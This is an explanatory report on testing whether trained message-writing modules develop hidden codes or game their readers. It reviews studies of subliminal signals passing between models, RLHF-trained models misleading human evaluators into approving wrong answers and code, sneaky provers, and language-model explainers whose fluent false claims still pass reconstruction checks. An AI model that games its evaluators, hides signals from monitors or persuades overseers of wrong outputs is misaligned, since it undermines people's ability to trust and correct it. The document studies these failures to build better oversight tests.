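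Two readers from different companies are not necessarily independent. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on true-or-false questions about a passage. It measured how closely two models' confidence in "true" rose and fell together across the questions, as a squared correlation between 0 and 1. This was 0.85 for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, slightly higher than the 0.84 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Much of that agreement arises because good models tend to be right about the same questions.

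Another test by Chlenski and colleagues is closer to a reader swap. They removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded how each model's confidence changed. For sentences in the passage, the typical squared correlation between two models was 0.40, and it fell to 0.02 when they shuffled the values among comparable sentences. So the models reacted to particular sentences in partly similar ways, which shows that model readers are not independent of one another. But these were ordinary sentences, and people might have reacted to them similarly too, so the result doesn't show that models share reactions people lack.

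### Signals that need a shared base model

Some signals pass mostly between models fine-tuned from the same base model. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a student model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the experiment. A teacher model that preferred a certain animal generated number sequences, and a filter removed explicit references to the animal. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer the same animal, but generally only if it shared the teacher's base model.

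Cloud and colleagues explain this by the starting weights that the teacher and student share. The teacher's preference is a change to its starting weights. When a student with the same starting weights learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, even on an unrelated subject, its weights move in a similar direction. The same numbers need not have that effect on a student with different starting weights.

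Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters wrote answers to general instructions. Training on those answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base model by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 in a second version of the experiment. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, while a control trained on an ordinary teacher's answers scored 9.3%.

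Tang and colleagues show that a hidden signal can sometimes pass between model families. They ran the number experiment on many pairs of small models and counted the students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student. In Pythia, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, and the median increase among those runs was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, it happened in 14% of runs, with a median increase of 2.5 points. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of sampled numbers, pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues also cite two papers in which preferences crossed between families through filtered natural-language text. An adviser also writes natural language, so the number experiments may overstate how well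 changing the model family blocks a hidden signal.

A larger difference is that the student's weights change as it trains on the data, while a held-out reader only reads a message. Subliminal learning is therefore not direct evidence that an adviser could send such signals to a frozen reader.

### What a reader from another family can detect

Testers should check which base model a reader was built from, not just which company sells it. Two companies may sell different fine-tuned versions of one base model, and swapping one for the other could preserve any signal that depends on the shared weights. A reader built from a different base model is less likely to pick up such a signal. A low transfer ratio with that reader is a useful warning, provided that human-written messages still help it.

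A high ratio is harder to interpret. The messages probably don't depend on a quirk of one base model, but people may still be unable to use them. Anyone who looked at the messages would notice gibberish. The greater risk is a fluent message, such as the phrase imagined earlier that makes a model check its arithmetic. If that phrase worked on most models, it would pass a perplexity check and a swap to any of those models.

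## Tests with human readers

Only a test with people will expose a fluent phrase that triggers the right behaviour in most models but means nothing special to people. The tester can have people do the task with the module's messages and score their work, have them predict what the original reader will do with each message, or ask them how clear or convincing they find each message.

The answers can differ widely. Suppose again that the advice for Matei is only that he likes brief reviews, and that GPT-4o mini responds with a ten-word review. A person who follows the same advice might write 150 words and earn a reward of 0.07. She would probably guess too high if asked to predict the length of the model's review, yet she might well rate the advice as perfectly clear.

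Of these measures, only task performance tests the same thing as a swap between models. In the formula for a reader's gain, U(m, R) is reader R's own score on the task, whether R is a model or a person. Ratings have no right answer, and predictions are scored against what the original reader does. In the invented case where "1,400 words" meant 1,000, someone who had watched enough reviews come back would learn to predict 1,000 every time, so her predictions would be perfect even though the number in the message was still false.

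An overseer may want to predict what the large model will do next, and people may be poor at this. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took two models' reasoning on 15 school mathematics problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. They asked 80 people with university degrees which of four deletions had changed the later sentence. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Education and experience with AI made no difference.

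One of their questions shows why this result is weak evidence about usefulness. The problem states that James runs 60 metres in each sprint, and the reasoning later includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed that sentence. Deleting an earlier sentence that repeated the 60 metres had no effect, presumably because the model could still read the figure in the problem. Few people would guess which deletion mattered, but anyone could use the text to work out how far James runs.

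Readers' preferences are an equally unreliable guide to their performance. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures of meals and a simulated AI's verdicts on their fat content, explained with either a set of similar meals or a list of main ingredients. People who predicted the AI's verdict preferred the similar meals. People who judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's recommendation available, preferred the ingredient lists, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw the similar meals.

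Ratings of reasoning text have the same limitation. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), 100 participants each rated one of four types of text. Raw reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 scored 3.46 for comprehensibility, while summaries, later explanations and verified reasoning scored between 4.27 and 4.56. People evidently found the raw text hard to follow, but they might still have been able to use it to answer a question.

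### Agreement between models and ratings by people

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, combined a swap between models with human ratings. They used five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, which supplies a patient's notes and asks for a clinical value. One model wrote its reasoning, OpenAI's o4-mini deleted any sentence that stated the answer, and the other models received the rest in place of their own reasoning. In another version, two models proposed each next sentence and a third picked the one to which it assigned the highest probability.

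Deleting the answers matters because a reader can copy a finished answer without understanding the rest of the text, as GPT-5 may have done with the Kalamang translations. The smallest model got 10% of the problems right with no reasoning and 39% with the complete reasoning of gpt-oss-20b. It got 26% after o4-mini deleted the answers from that reasoning, so nearly half of its gain had depended on them. Pal and colleagues told o4-mini to keep every hint, and some texts may still have left the reader only one subtraction to do.

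Sharing the reasoning raised the rate at which two models gave the same answer from 25% to 66%. On a second benchmark, where the models had to infer an instruction from examples, it raised a similarity score for their answers from 54% to 62%.

Accuracy on the medical problems rose much less. It averaged 29% with no reasoning and 32% when each model used its own. It was 37% to 39% with reasoning from any of the three stronger models, and 38% to 40% with the jointly written texts. Reasoning from the two weaker models lowered it to 23% or 24%. The model gpt-oss-20b got 45% right with no reasoning and 24% with the smallest model's reasoning.

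At least 25 of the 66 percentage points of agreement must have been agreement on the same wrong answer. Two models cannot both give the right answer more often than the less accurate one does, and average accuracy was at most 41% with every shared text.

Pal and colleagues also trained two small models on these problems with reinforcement learning, then gave the five other models the reasoning that these two produced before and after training.

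| Writer of the reasoning | Writer's own accuracy | Other models' accuracy | Other models' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, before | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, after | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

By agreement, the DeepSeek model improved more than Llama, by 28 points to 21. By accuracy, its reasoning was of no more use to other models after training than before, while Llama's raised their accuracy by 19 points. (The starting agreement of 0.11 is surprisingly low for models that were right 30% of the time on average, since they would normally get the same easy problems right. The size of that rise is therefore uncertain.)

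The score for a swap should be accuracy, or whatever else supplied the original reward. Agreement among readers shows that a text influences them, but a mistaken text can influence them as much as a correct one. If a message gives a patient's weight in pounds where the formula needs kilograms, everyone who follows it will get the same wrong value, and a reader who notices and corrects the mistake will score worse on agreement. Agreement can still help with diagnosis. If several held-out readers agree with one another but not with the original reader, the original reader is probably interpreting the words in an unusual way.

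The people in this study only rated the reasoning. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare each scored the texts for five problems on five-point scales for clarity, ease of following and confidence in their own understanding, and ranked the texts. Texts that made models agree more also got higher ratings. Accuracy was less strongly related to the ratings.

That comparison included only four sources of text, and they were almost equally useful to models, which averaged 38% to 40% accuracy with them. The ratings could hardly have tracked such a small difference in usefulness. The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b scored 1.16 points lower for clarity than that of DAPO-Qwen-32B, though models did about equally well with both. Pal and colleagues explain that they asked for ratings because many participants lacked the medical knowledge to do the calculations. That was a good reason not to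 score these participants on the task, but it means the study provides no evidence that anyone could use the texts.

### Checking a solution in 45 seconds

In an older study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did give people a task with right and wrong answers. They trained a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics, at first rewarding it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, began to include several methods for each problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

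Kirchner and colleagues then showed solutions from different stages of training to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each was correct. Every contractor saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions and got no feedback. After removing four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors with the highly optimised solutions as with less optimised ones.

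Checking a solution measures what people can get out of the text, although the reward came from a different task. Some of the loss may come from length alone, because 45 seconds might be enough to check one derivation but not three. Problem difficulty may also contribute, because the comparison needs incorrect solutions, and a better model produces those mostly on harder problems. Consistent with this, the loss was largest on problems that the model could not solve reliably.

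As a remedy, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the model for convincing a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round of training had two stages.

1. The verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from all earlier rounds.
2. The large model, or prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for solutions that were incorrect and convinced the verifier.

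The sneaky role prevents the simplest kind of interface gaming. If some phrase makes the verifier accept any solution, the sneaky prover will use it in wrong solutions, and the verifier will learn to discount it in the next round of training, which a frozen reader doesn't get.

Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they did as well as with solutions from before training, and the prover solved more problems than it had then. The contractors were held-out readers, and a style that developed to suit a small model also suited them. But the prover's accuracy improved only half as much as that of the model rewarded for correct answers alone.

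The size of the verifier affected the result. The main experiment used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier was ten times smaller than that, the prover filled its solutions with sentences about introducing "useful notations". When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved many problems but wrote illegibly. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that similar to itself, but they say poorly chosen settings may be to blame.

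When the researchers dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, human accuracy did not improve significantly. This result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so any real change in the solutions could have been confused with the effects of practice or fatigue. The researchers randomised the assignment for the main study.

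Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the original study's loss of accuracy, where they put accuracy at 60% compared with 80%. They first train a solver for correctness alone, then train a second model to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier can check them, without changing the answer. On school mathematics, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were correct. Their own version of the earlier method got 22.3%.

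The rewriter is a module much like an adviser, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. They observe only that its solutions became shorter and better structured during training. A small verifier's approval is weaker evidence than the contractors' judgements, especially since an even smaller verifier brought little visible improvement.

### Approval without correctness

People who check a model's work can also be wrong about it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most research on verifying model outputs either uses the checker for training or assumes the checker is right. A well-known study challenged the assumption that human checkers are right.

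Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward usually comes from a reward model that imitates human judgements. One of their models answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. They rewarded another for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because people who check programs tend to write a few simple tests.

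Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could refer to the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, points | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
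|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before training. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's passed 58.3%. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote, and its tangled structure made the error hard to find by reading.

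In a reader swap, the same judgements would give opposite results depending on how the tester scored them. Counting approvals would suggest that the training had transferred well to people, but counting correct judgements would show that people did worse with the trained model's outputs. Approval is a form of preference, and a module that has learned to persuade can raise it without giving the reader anything useful.

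Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code for the story task cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models never received the story. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

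Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the general reward model the full story, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but kept the old cuts, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators cannot check everything either. The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and included no people. The code for the programming task had also cut short about a third of the problems, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that task with the full text.

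The people in the original study still approved more wrong answers, and the flaw may explain why the persuasion worked on them. The reward model had no access to the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The evaluators had the story, but it ran to about 5,000 tokens, far more than anyone can read carefully in three minutes, so they also had to rely largely on the argument. A module that exploits one reader's inability to check may succeed with any reader who cannot check, including people.

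### Drift or missing expertise

A human test can also raise a false alarm when people lack the knowledge to use a good message. This was hardly an issue in the image games, where anyone could look at the pictures, but many people would get a tax calculation wrong even with flawless advice.

If human readers do worse with a module's outputs after training than before, that is better evidence of drift than if they do no better. Wen and colleagues' programmers had the same skills and the same ten minutes for both sets of programs, so a lack of expertise alone cannot explain why they made more mistakes with the programs written after training. If they had done equally well with both sets, a lack of expertise would have been a natural explanation.

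Even if human readers get less from the messages after training, that is not conclusive evidence of drift, because training can make messages more technical. Asawa and colleagues' software adviser gave a four-part plan before training and a search command afterwards. Someone who can't program might get something from the plan but nothing from the command, even though the command has its usual meaning to programmers.

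The control with human-written messages can distinguish drift from readers' lack of expertise, as long as an expert writes the messages and their readers have the same background as the module's readers. In the invented scores below, a module writes advice on medical calculations, and different members of each group receive advice from different sources.

| Readers | Untrained module's advice | Expert's advice | Trained module's advice | Likely explanation |
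|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay readers | 20 | 22 | 21 | The readers lack the necessary knowledge |
| Nurses, case 1 | 45 | 65 | 63 | The module's advice is usable |
| Nurses, case 2 | 45 | 65 | 48 | Drift, or advice tailored to the original reader |

The lay readers' result is not evidence for or against drift. They gain one point from training, but because they gain only two from the expert, the small gain doesn't show a failure to transfer. The nurses' result is informative because they can use good advice, though the tester would still have to rule out honest tailoring in their case.

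The expert's advice must require as much background knowledge as the module's. If she writes for beginners, she will explain terms that the module's outputs leave unexplained, and lay readers will do better with her advice even if the module's is accurate and in plain professional English. A tester would then mistake missing background for drift. It is safer to ask the expert to write for a competent colleague, at about the module's usual length and in its format. Giving both groups the same time limit keeps the tester from mistaking slow reading for drift.

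Qualified readers may also do well without any advice. The tester can then choose problems that these readers get wrong on their own, as with strong model readers.

Messages that contain a finished answer need another control. Buçinca and colleagues had one group make decisions without the AI's help, while another saw its recommendation but no explanation. A tester could likewise give some people only the answer from each message. If they do as well as people who get the whole message, the rest of it isn't helping human readers and could drift a long way without affecting their scores.

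A tester who can choose the task can avoid most of the problem by picking one that requires no special knowledge. Sullivan and Koller had models finish reasoning that broke off before the answer, and almost any adult could finish one of the worked examples in their prompts. In it, some tickets cost 4 × 9 = $36, and the text stops at "Sam's change is 50 −", leaving the reader to work out $14. If people could finish such passages from the untrained model but not from the trained one, the tester would have little reason to attribute the failure to their education.

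## Rewriting the message instead of changing the reader

All the tests so far give the same message to different readers. A companion test keeps the original reader and has a person or another model rewrite each message in different words, keeping its meaning. The reader then does the task again with the new version. The score should barely move if the benefit came from the meaning, but fall if it came from the wording.

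Rewriting the message while keeping the same reader avoids several of the false alarms that come with swapping readers. The reader's ability, knowledge and headroom stay the same, so they can't explain a lower score. Messages honestly tailored to the reader also pass, because a reminder about minus signs still helps a reader that drops them, whatever its wording.

Rewriting can itself lower scores, and the tester has to allow for this. Suppose the original reader scores 60 with the untrained module's messages and 80 with the trained module's, and rewriting lowers these scores to 57 and 74. The untrained module's score drops by three points, so about half of the trained module's six-point drop is probably due to clumsy rewriting. It is therefore fairer to compare 74 with 57, which shows that the trained module kept 17 of its 20 points, or 0.85, than to compare it with the original 60, which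 gives only 14.

### What each test misses

Rewriting the message misses a code that lies in its claims rather than its wording. In the invented case where "1,400 words" means 1,000 to GPT-4o mini, a rewriter might change the phrase to "roughly fourteen hundred words" or translate the advice into French. GPT-4o mini would still write about 1,000 words, and the score would not drop. Swapping in a reader that counts properly would expose the false number. Rewriting is more likely to break the code that uses "punk" for "child", because that code depends on one particular word. If a rewriter used "young hooligan" instead, the German would probably be about a hooligan.

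Rewriting the message can catch what swapping one model for another misses. A phrase that makes most models check their arithmetic would help a held-out model as much as the original reader, but a paraphrase might remove it. The same is true of tone in a loan summary, if the rewriter flattens it, and of answers whose phrasing carries information, as in the 2022 contest on latent knowledge.

The test also raises false alarms when the exact form of a message matters for ordinary reasons. For example, the software adviser's search command stops working if someone rephrases it. Other messages, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", can't be paraphrased because they have no meaning to preserve, but discovering this already shows the tester that the text is not ordinary English.

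### Natural language autoencoders

The best-documented rewrite tests concern a tool for examining the internal workings of language models. As a model processes text, it computes activations, long lists of numbers that people cannot interpret directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from those words. They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

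The method uses three copies of one language model, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains for general readers.

1. The target model, which stays frozen, reads a text, and the experimenters record its activation at one layer and one token.
2. The verbalizer receives that activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor sees only the explanation and produces an estimate of the activation.
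4. Training rewards the verbalizer when the estimate is close, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its next estimates closer.

The verbalizer is the module here, and the reconstructor is its reader. The reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer instead of staying frozen, so the two could develop conventions like using "punk" for "child".

The score is the fraction of variance explained. Write h for an activation, ĥ for its reconstruction and h̄ for the average of all the activations. Then

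fraction of variance explained = 1 − E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ] / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ].

A reconstructor that always output the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the activations' mean squared distance from their average is 0.50 and the reconstructions' mean squared error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Anthropic's autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

### How the explanations stood up to rewriting

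Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, and the losses did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims lowered the score much more, as did compressing the explanation to two or three sentences. Both of these rewrites took out information, so these larger losses are not good evidence of a code.

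The quality of the writing still declined steadily through training, unsurprisingly, since the reward did not depend on it. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. Those runs lacked the supervised start that Anthropic later added, in which both models first learn from summaries written by Claude. A penalty for moving too far from the verbalizer's initial style also helped keep the text readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably produce a code anyway, although they have not seen it happen.

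Outside researchers have repeated the rewrite test on the autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), the original explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Function words masked | 85% |
| Synonyms substituted | 83% |
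| Words shuffled | 37% |
| Content words masked | 4% |

Shuffling words is a much harsher test than shuffling bullet points because it changes the meaning of ordinary English. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" contain the same words but mean different things. The large loss is therefore not evidence of a code. The reconstructor evidently depends on the content words and their arrangement, as any reader would.

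Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, expected to find a private dialect in the same autoencoder and mostly did not. The median paraphrase moved the reconstruction 2.1% as far as substituting the explanation of a different conversation did. But about 5% of the paraphrases moved it more than 25% as far, even though a model acting as judge had accepted them as faithful, and nothing in the text showed which ones would do this. A tester should therefore look at the spread of losses as well as the average.

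The rewriter in that experiment was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is closely related to both the verbalizer and the reconstructor. If all three share a habit from their original training, the rewriter may preserve it without anyone noticing. The rewriter, like the held-out reader in a swap, should therefore come from a different model family.

One proposal would put unrelated paraphrasers between the verbalizer and the reconstructor during training, so that only information that survives rewriting earns a reward. This should discourage codes that depend on wording, but the verbalizer could still encode information in false claims, which a faithful paraphraser preserves. A later paraphrase test would also no longer be an independent check.

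### Training that starts from false descriptions

A 2026 replication on Qwen2.5-7B shows that a good score is weak evidence that a description is true. The experimenters used Anthropic's published code with a fifth of the documents. The normal procedure starts with supervised training on Claude's descriptions of what a model might be thinking about as it reads a passage. The experimenters trained one autoencoder on such descriptions and another on descriptions that Claude was told to make related to the passage but entirely false. For example, Claude wrote that the craft in an advertisement about Latin American textile art came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

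After training, Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new passages into separate claims and judged how plausible each was, given the passage.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the supervised start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the supervised start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

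The false start reduced variance explained by only 0.02, but the resulting explanations contained about a tenth as many plausible claims as those from the normal version. Reward training slightly raised the plausibility of the false-start explanations and lowered that of the normal ones by almost two thirds.

The experiment covers one small model and a small training set, and even the normal version did poorly. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 got 64% of its claims about themes right and 24% of its claims about details. Its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, so accuracy and reconstruction do not rise together across models either.

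### Why a successful reader did not make the text true

The reconstructor needs text that distinguishes one activation from another. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can do this while describing the activation wrongly. Similarly, a library shelf mark leads to exactly one book but gives almost no information about its contents.

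Denamganaï found that the reconstructor matched an activation to its own explanation over another conversation's in all 320 comparisons. It matched the activation to the original explanation over a version with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with 35 conversations the difference could be chance. One of the false versions changed "trademark" to "copyright". Such edits added an average of 0.06 degrees to the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation, while light paraphrases that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees. With a reader this insensitive to individual facts, a message will pass the rewrite test whether its facts are right or wrong.

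Fluency is no better a guide to whether a description is true, because it came from the initial supervised training and the penalty on changes of style. Claude's false descriptions were as fluent as its true ones.

The experimenters behind the false start suggest two ways in which the reconstruction could have worked.

A few accurate words may be enough for reconstruction. Even when Claude made up everything else, it usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly. In the textile example, it got the final word, "wheat", right. An explanation normally ends with a paragraph on the last token, and a deletion test in *some observations about nla explanations* suggested that this paragraph matters most for reconstruction. In a side experiment, the replicators kept only that paragraph in the supervised start, and the resulting autoencoder still reached 0.67.

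The falsehoods may follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one sort of detail for passages on crafts and another for passages on law, the reconstructor can learn which topic each sort of detail indicates. The experimenters compare this to subliminal learning through number sequences. The phrase "Portuguese fishing villages," though plain English, would then be a code for textile art.

### What a held-out reader adds

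Rewriting cannot tell these two explanations apart, since a faithful paraphrase keeps both the quoted words and the false claims, but swapping the reader might. The tester would train a new reconstructor on true descriptions and then give it the text from the false-start verbalizer. If the quoted words carry the information, the new reconstructor should do nearly as well as the old one. If the false claims carry it, the new reconstructor should do much worse, because it would interpret them literally. To separate a mixture of the two, the tester could delete the quotations and run both readers again. These predictions come from reasoning, since the replication did not include a swap.

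Dingeto has published an experiment with this kind of swap on much smaller models. The target models read stories made by filling slots in a template, so the truth of every claim was known. In one story Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the explanation put her at a market with a mirror. Changing "market" to another place made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor was relying on a false word. False words served as codes in this way in all five runs with standard training.

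Dingeto then used a second reconstructor that had never seen the pair's explanations. In the slots that carried codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The new reconstructor still relied on the true claims, so general weakness does not explain the fall, and this comparison serves the same purpose as the human-written control. A paraphrase would probably have missed these codes, because any faithful version would still put Mia at the market.

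A held-out reader can also succeed with text whose claims are mostly unsupported or false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave a DeepSeek model explanations from Anthropic's four released autoencoders and had it answer questions about the original passages without seeing them. It got 79% to 86% of the classification questions right, even though more than 75% of the claims in the explanations were unsupported by the passage or contradicted it. When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders of their own, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate.

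Both results can hold because many questions depend only on the general theme. In an example from *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, which presents an independent invention of the method, the passage was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the explanation was about Sarah giving away marbles. A reader of that explanation could correctly answer that the passage is about a woman giving things away, but would get her name wrong. The DeepSeek test also differs from a strict swap, since answering questions is not the task that supplied the reward.

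Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that such text can still be useful. For example, Qwen3-8B inferred a writer's native language more accurately from explanations of its activations than from the writer's essay. But after the first 100 training steps, the explanations became less useful for some other questions, such as when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones made the explanations more accurate when done for the last 50 steps, but made them vague when done throughout training.

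Neither swapping the reader nor rewriting the message checks whether the message is true. When the message explains a model's activations, a tester can at least check its claims about the passage against the passage itself. The tester has no such reference for claims about what the model was thinking, which are the claims an auditor most wants to rely on.

### Combining the two results

The table applies only if the human-written control messages still help both readers, and still help the original reader after rewriting. Otherwise, a weak held-out reader or a careless rewriter could have caused any of the losses.

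| Gain with a held-out reader | Gain with the original reader after rewriting | What this suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly survives | Mostly survives | The benefit comes from meaning that other readers can use, though the claims may be false | Compare the claims with the facts |
| Mostly survives | Mostly disappears | Several models respond to the same wording or tone, or the task needs an exact form such as a command | Test with people, and look at what the rewriter changed |
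| Mostly disappears | Mostly survives | The claims mean something unusual to the original reader, as with "1,400 words", or the advice is honestly tailored to it | Compare the instructions with what the original reader does, and swap in advice that a person has tailored to it |
| Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears | The benefit depends on particular wording and a particular reader, which is the clearest sign of interface gaming | Restore the original phrases one at a time to find which ones matter |
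| Any result | Nobody can rewrite the message because it has no clear meaning | The text has drifted visibly, even if other models can use it | Test with people |

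## Choosing readers, sample sizes and cost

A tester who chooses readers or decides how large a loss matters after seeing some results can conclude that almost any module has drifted, or that none has. Most of the work, including these choices, therefore comes before training.

1. Before training, save the untrained module's messages for every test item and have someone write control messages for at least some of them. Run every reader on both sets, and replace any reader that the human-written messages don't help.
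2. Write down each reader's exact version and prompt template, the number of items, the score, and the result that will count as an alarm. Keep one reader in reserve.
3. At several checkpoints during training, give the module's messages for a small set of items to the cheaper readers.
4. After training, run the full test, including the reserve reader, on items that nobody used for training, monitoring or choosing among versions.
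5. After an alarm, compare the result with the controls and then test the messages with people.
6. Also test a random sample of the modules that pass with people, since model readers can't reveal drift that they all miss.

The baselines need to be run before the end of training, because companies update and withdraw their models. Testing checkpoints along the way shows when a gap opens. In *MONA*, swapping the reader reduced performance only a little early in training and more later. A tester with only the final result would not know which earlier version to go back to.

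### Which readers to include

For a single comparison, the fairest second reader is a model from another family that scores about the same as the original reader when given the untrained module's messages. Cui and colleagues used such a pair, Qwen and Llama, so headroom hardly affected their results.

The readers in a larger panel should also vary in ability. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models make the same mistakes when judging which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The average between leading models and small open ones was 0.07.

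Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula to convert such correlations into a number of independent judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

independent ones. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2. By the same formula, six leading models in the study by Hossain and colleagues were worth 1.9, and adding five small open models raised that to 3.8.

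These numbers come from judging answers, not from using advice, so they are only a rough guide to a panel of readers. Still, they suggest that five leading models would provide much less than five times the evidence of one. Small models make a panel more varied, but they are also the most likely to raise false alarms, because they may be unable to use even good advice.

The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* concludes that models do if they have the same developer or base architecture. But in the judging study, leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were with one another (0.40). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no clear family effect among 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. Varying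 the base model is still worthwhile, because some hidden signals pass mainly between models with the same base.

Each reader also needs a prompt format that suits it. The message has to stay the same, but the tester can adapt the instructions around it. It is best to adapt them using the human-written messages and to finish before training starts, because adjusting a template until the module's own messages work would hide the failures the test is meant to detect.

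### When a reader stops being held out

Suppose a team saves ten versions of a module and keeps the one that scores best with Claude. If all ten are equally good and the team tests each on a different set of 400 items, the winner's score will be about 3.3 points too high on average, by chance. Retesting the winner on new items would remove that error, but the winner may still be the version that best suits Claude's quirks.

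Wang and colleagues show that testing on new items reveals little about a module's quirks if the reader stays the same. Their large-vocabulary speaker did well on new games with its training listener, but not with held-out listeners. If a module was trained with an ensemble of listeners, every member of that ensemble counts as an original reader.

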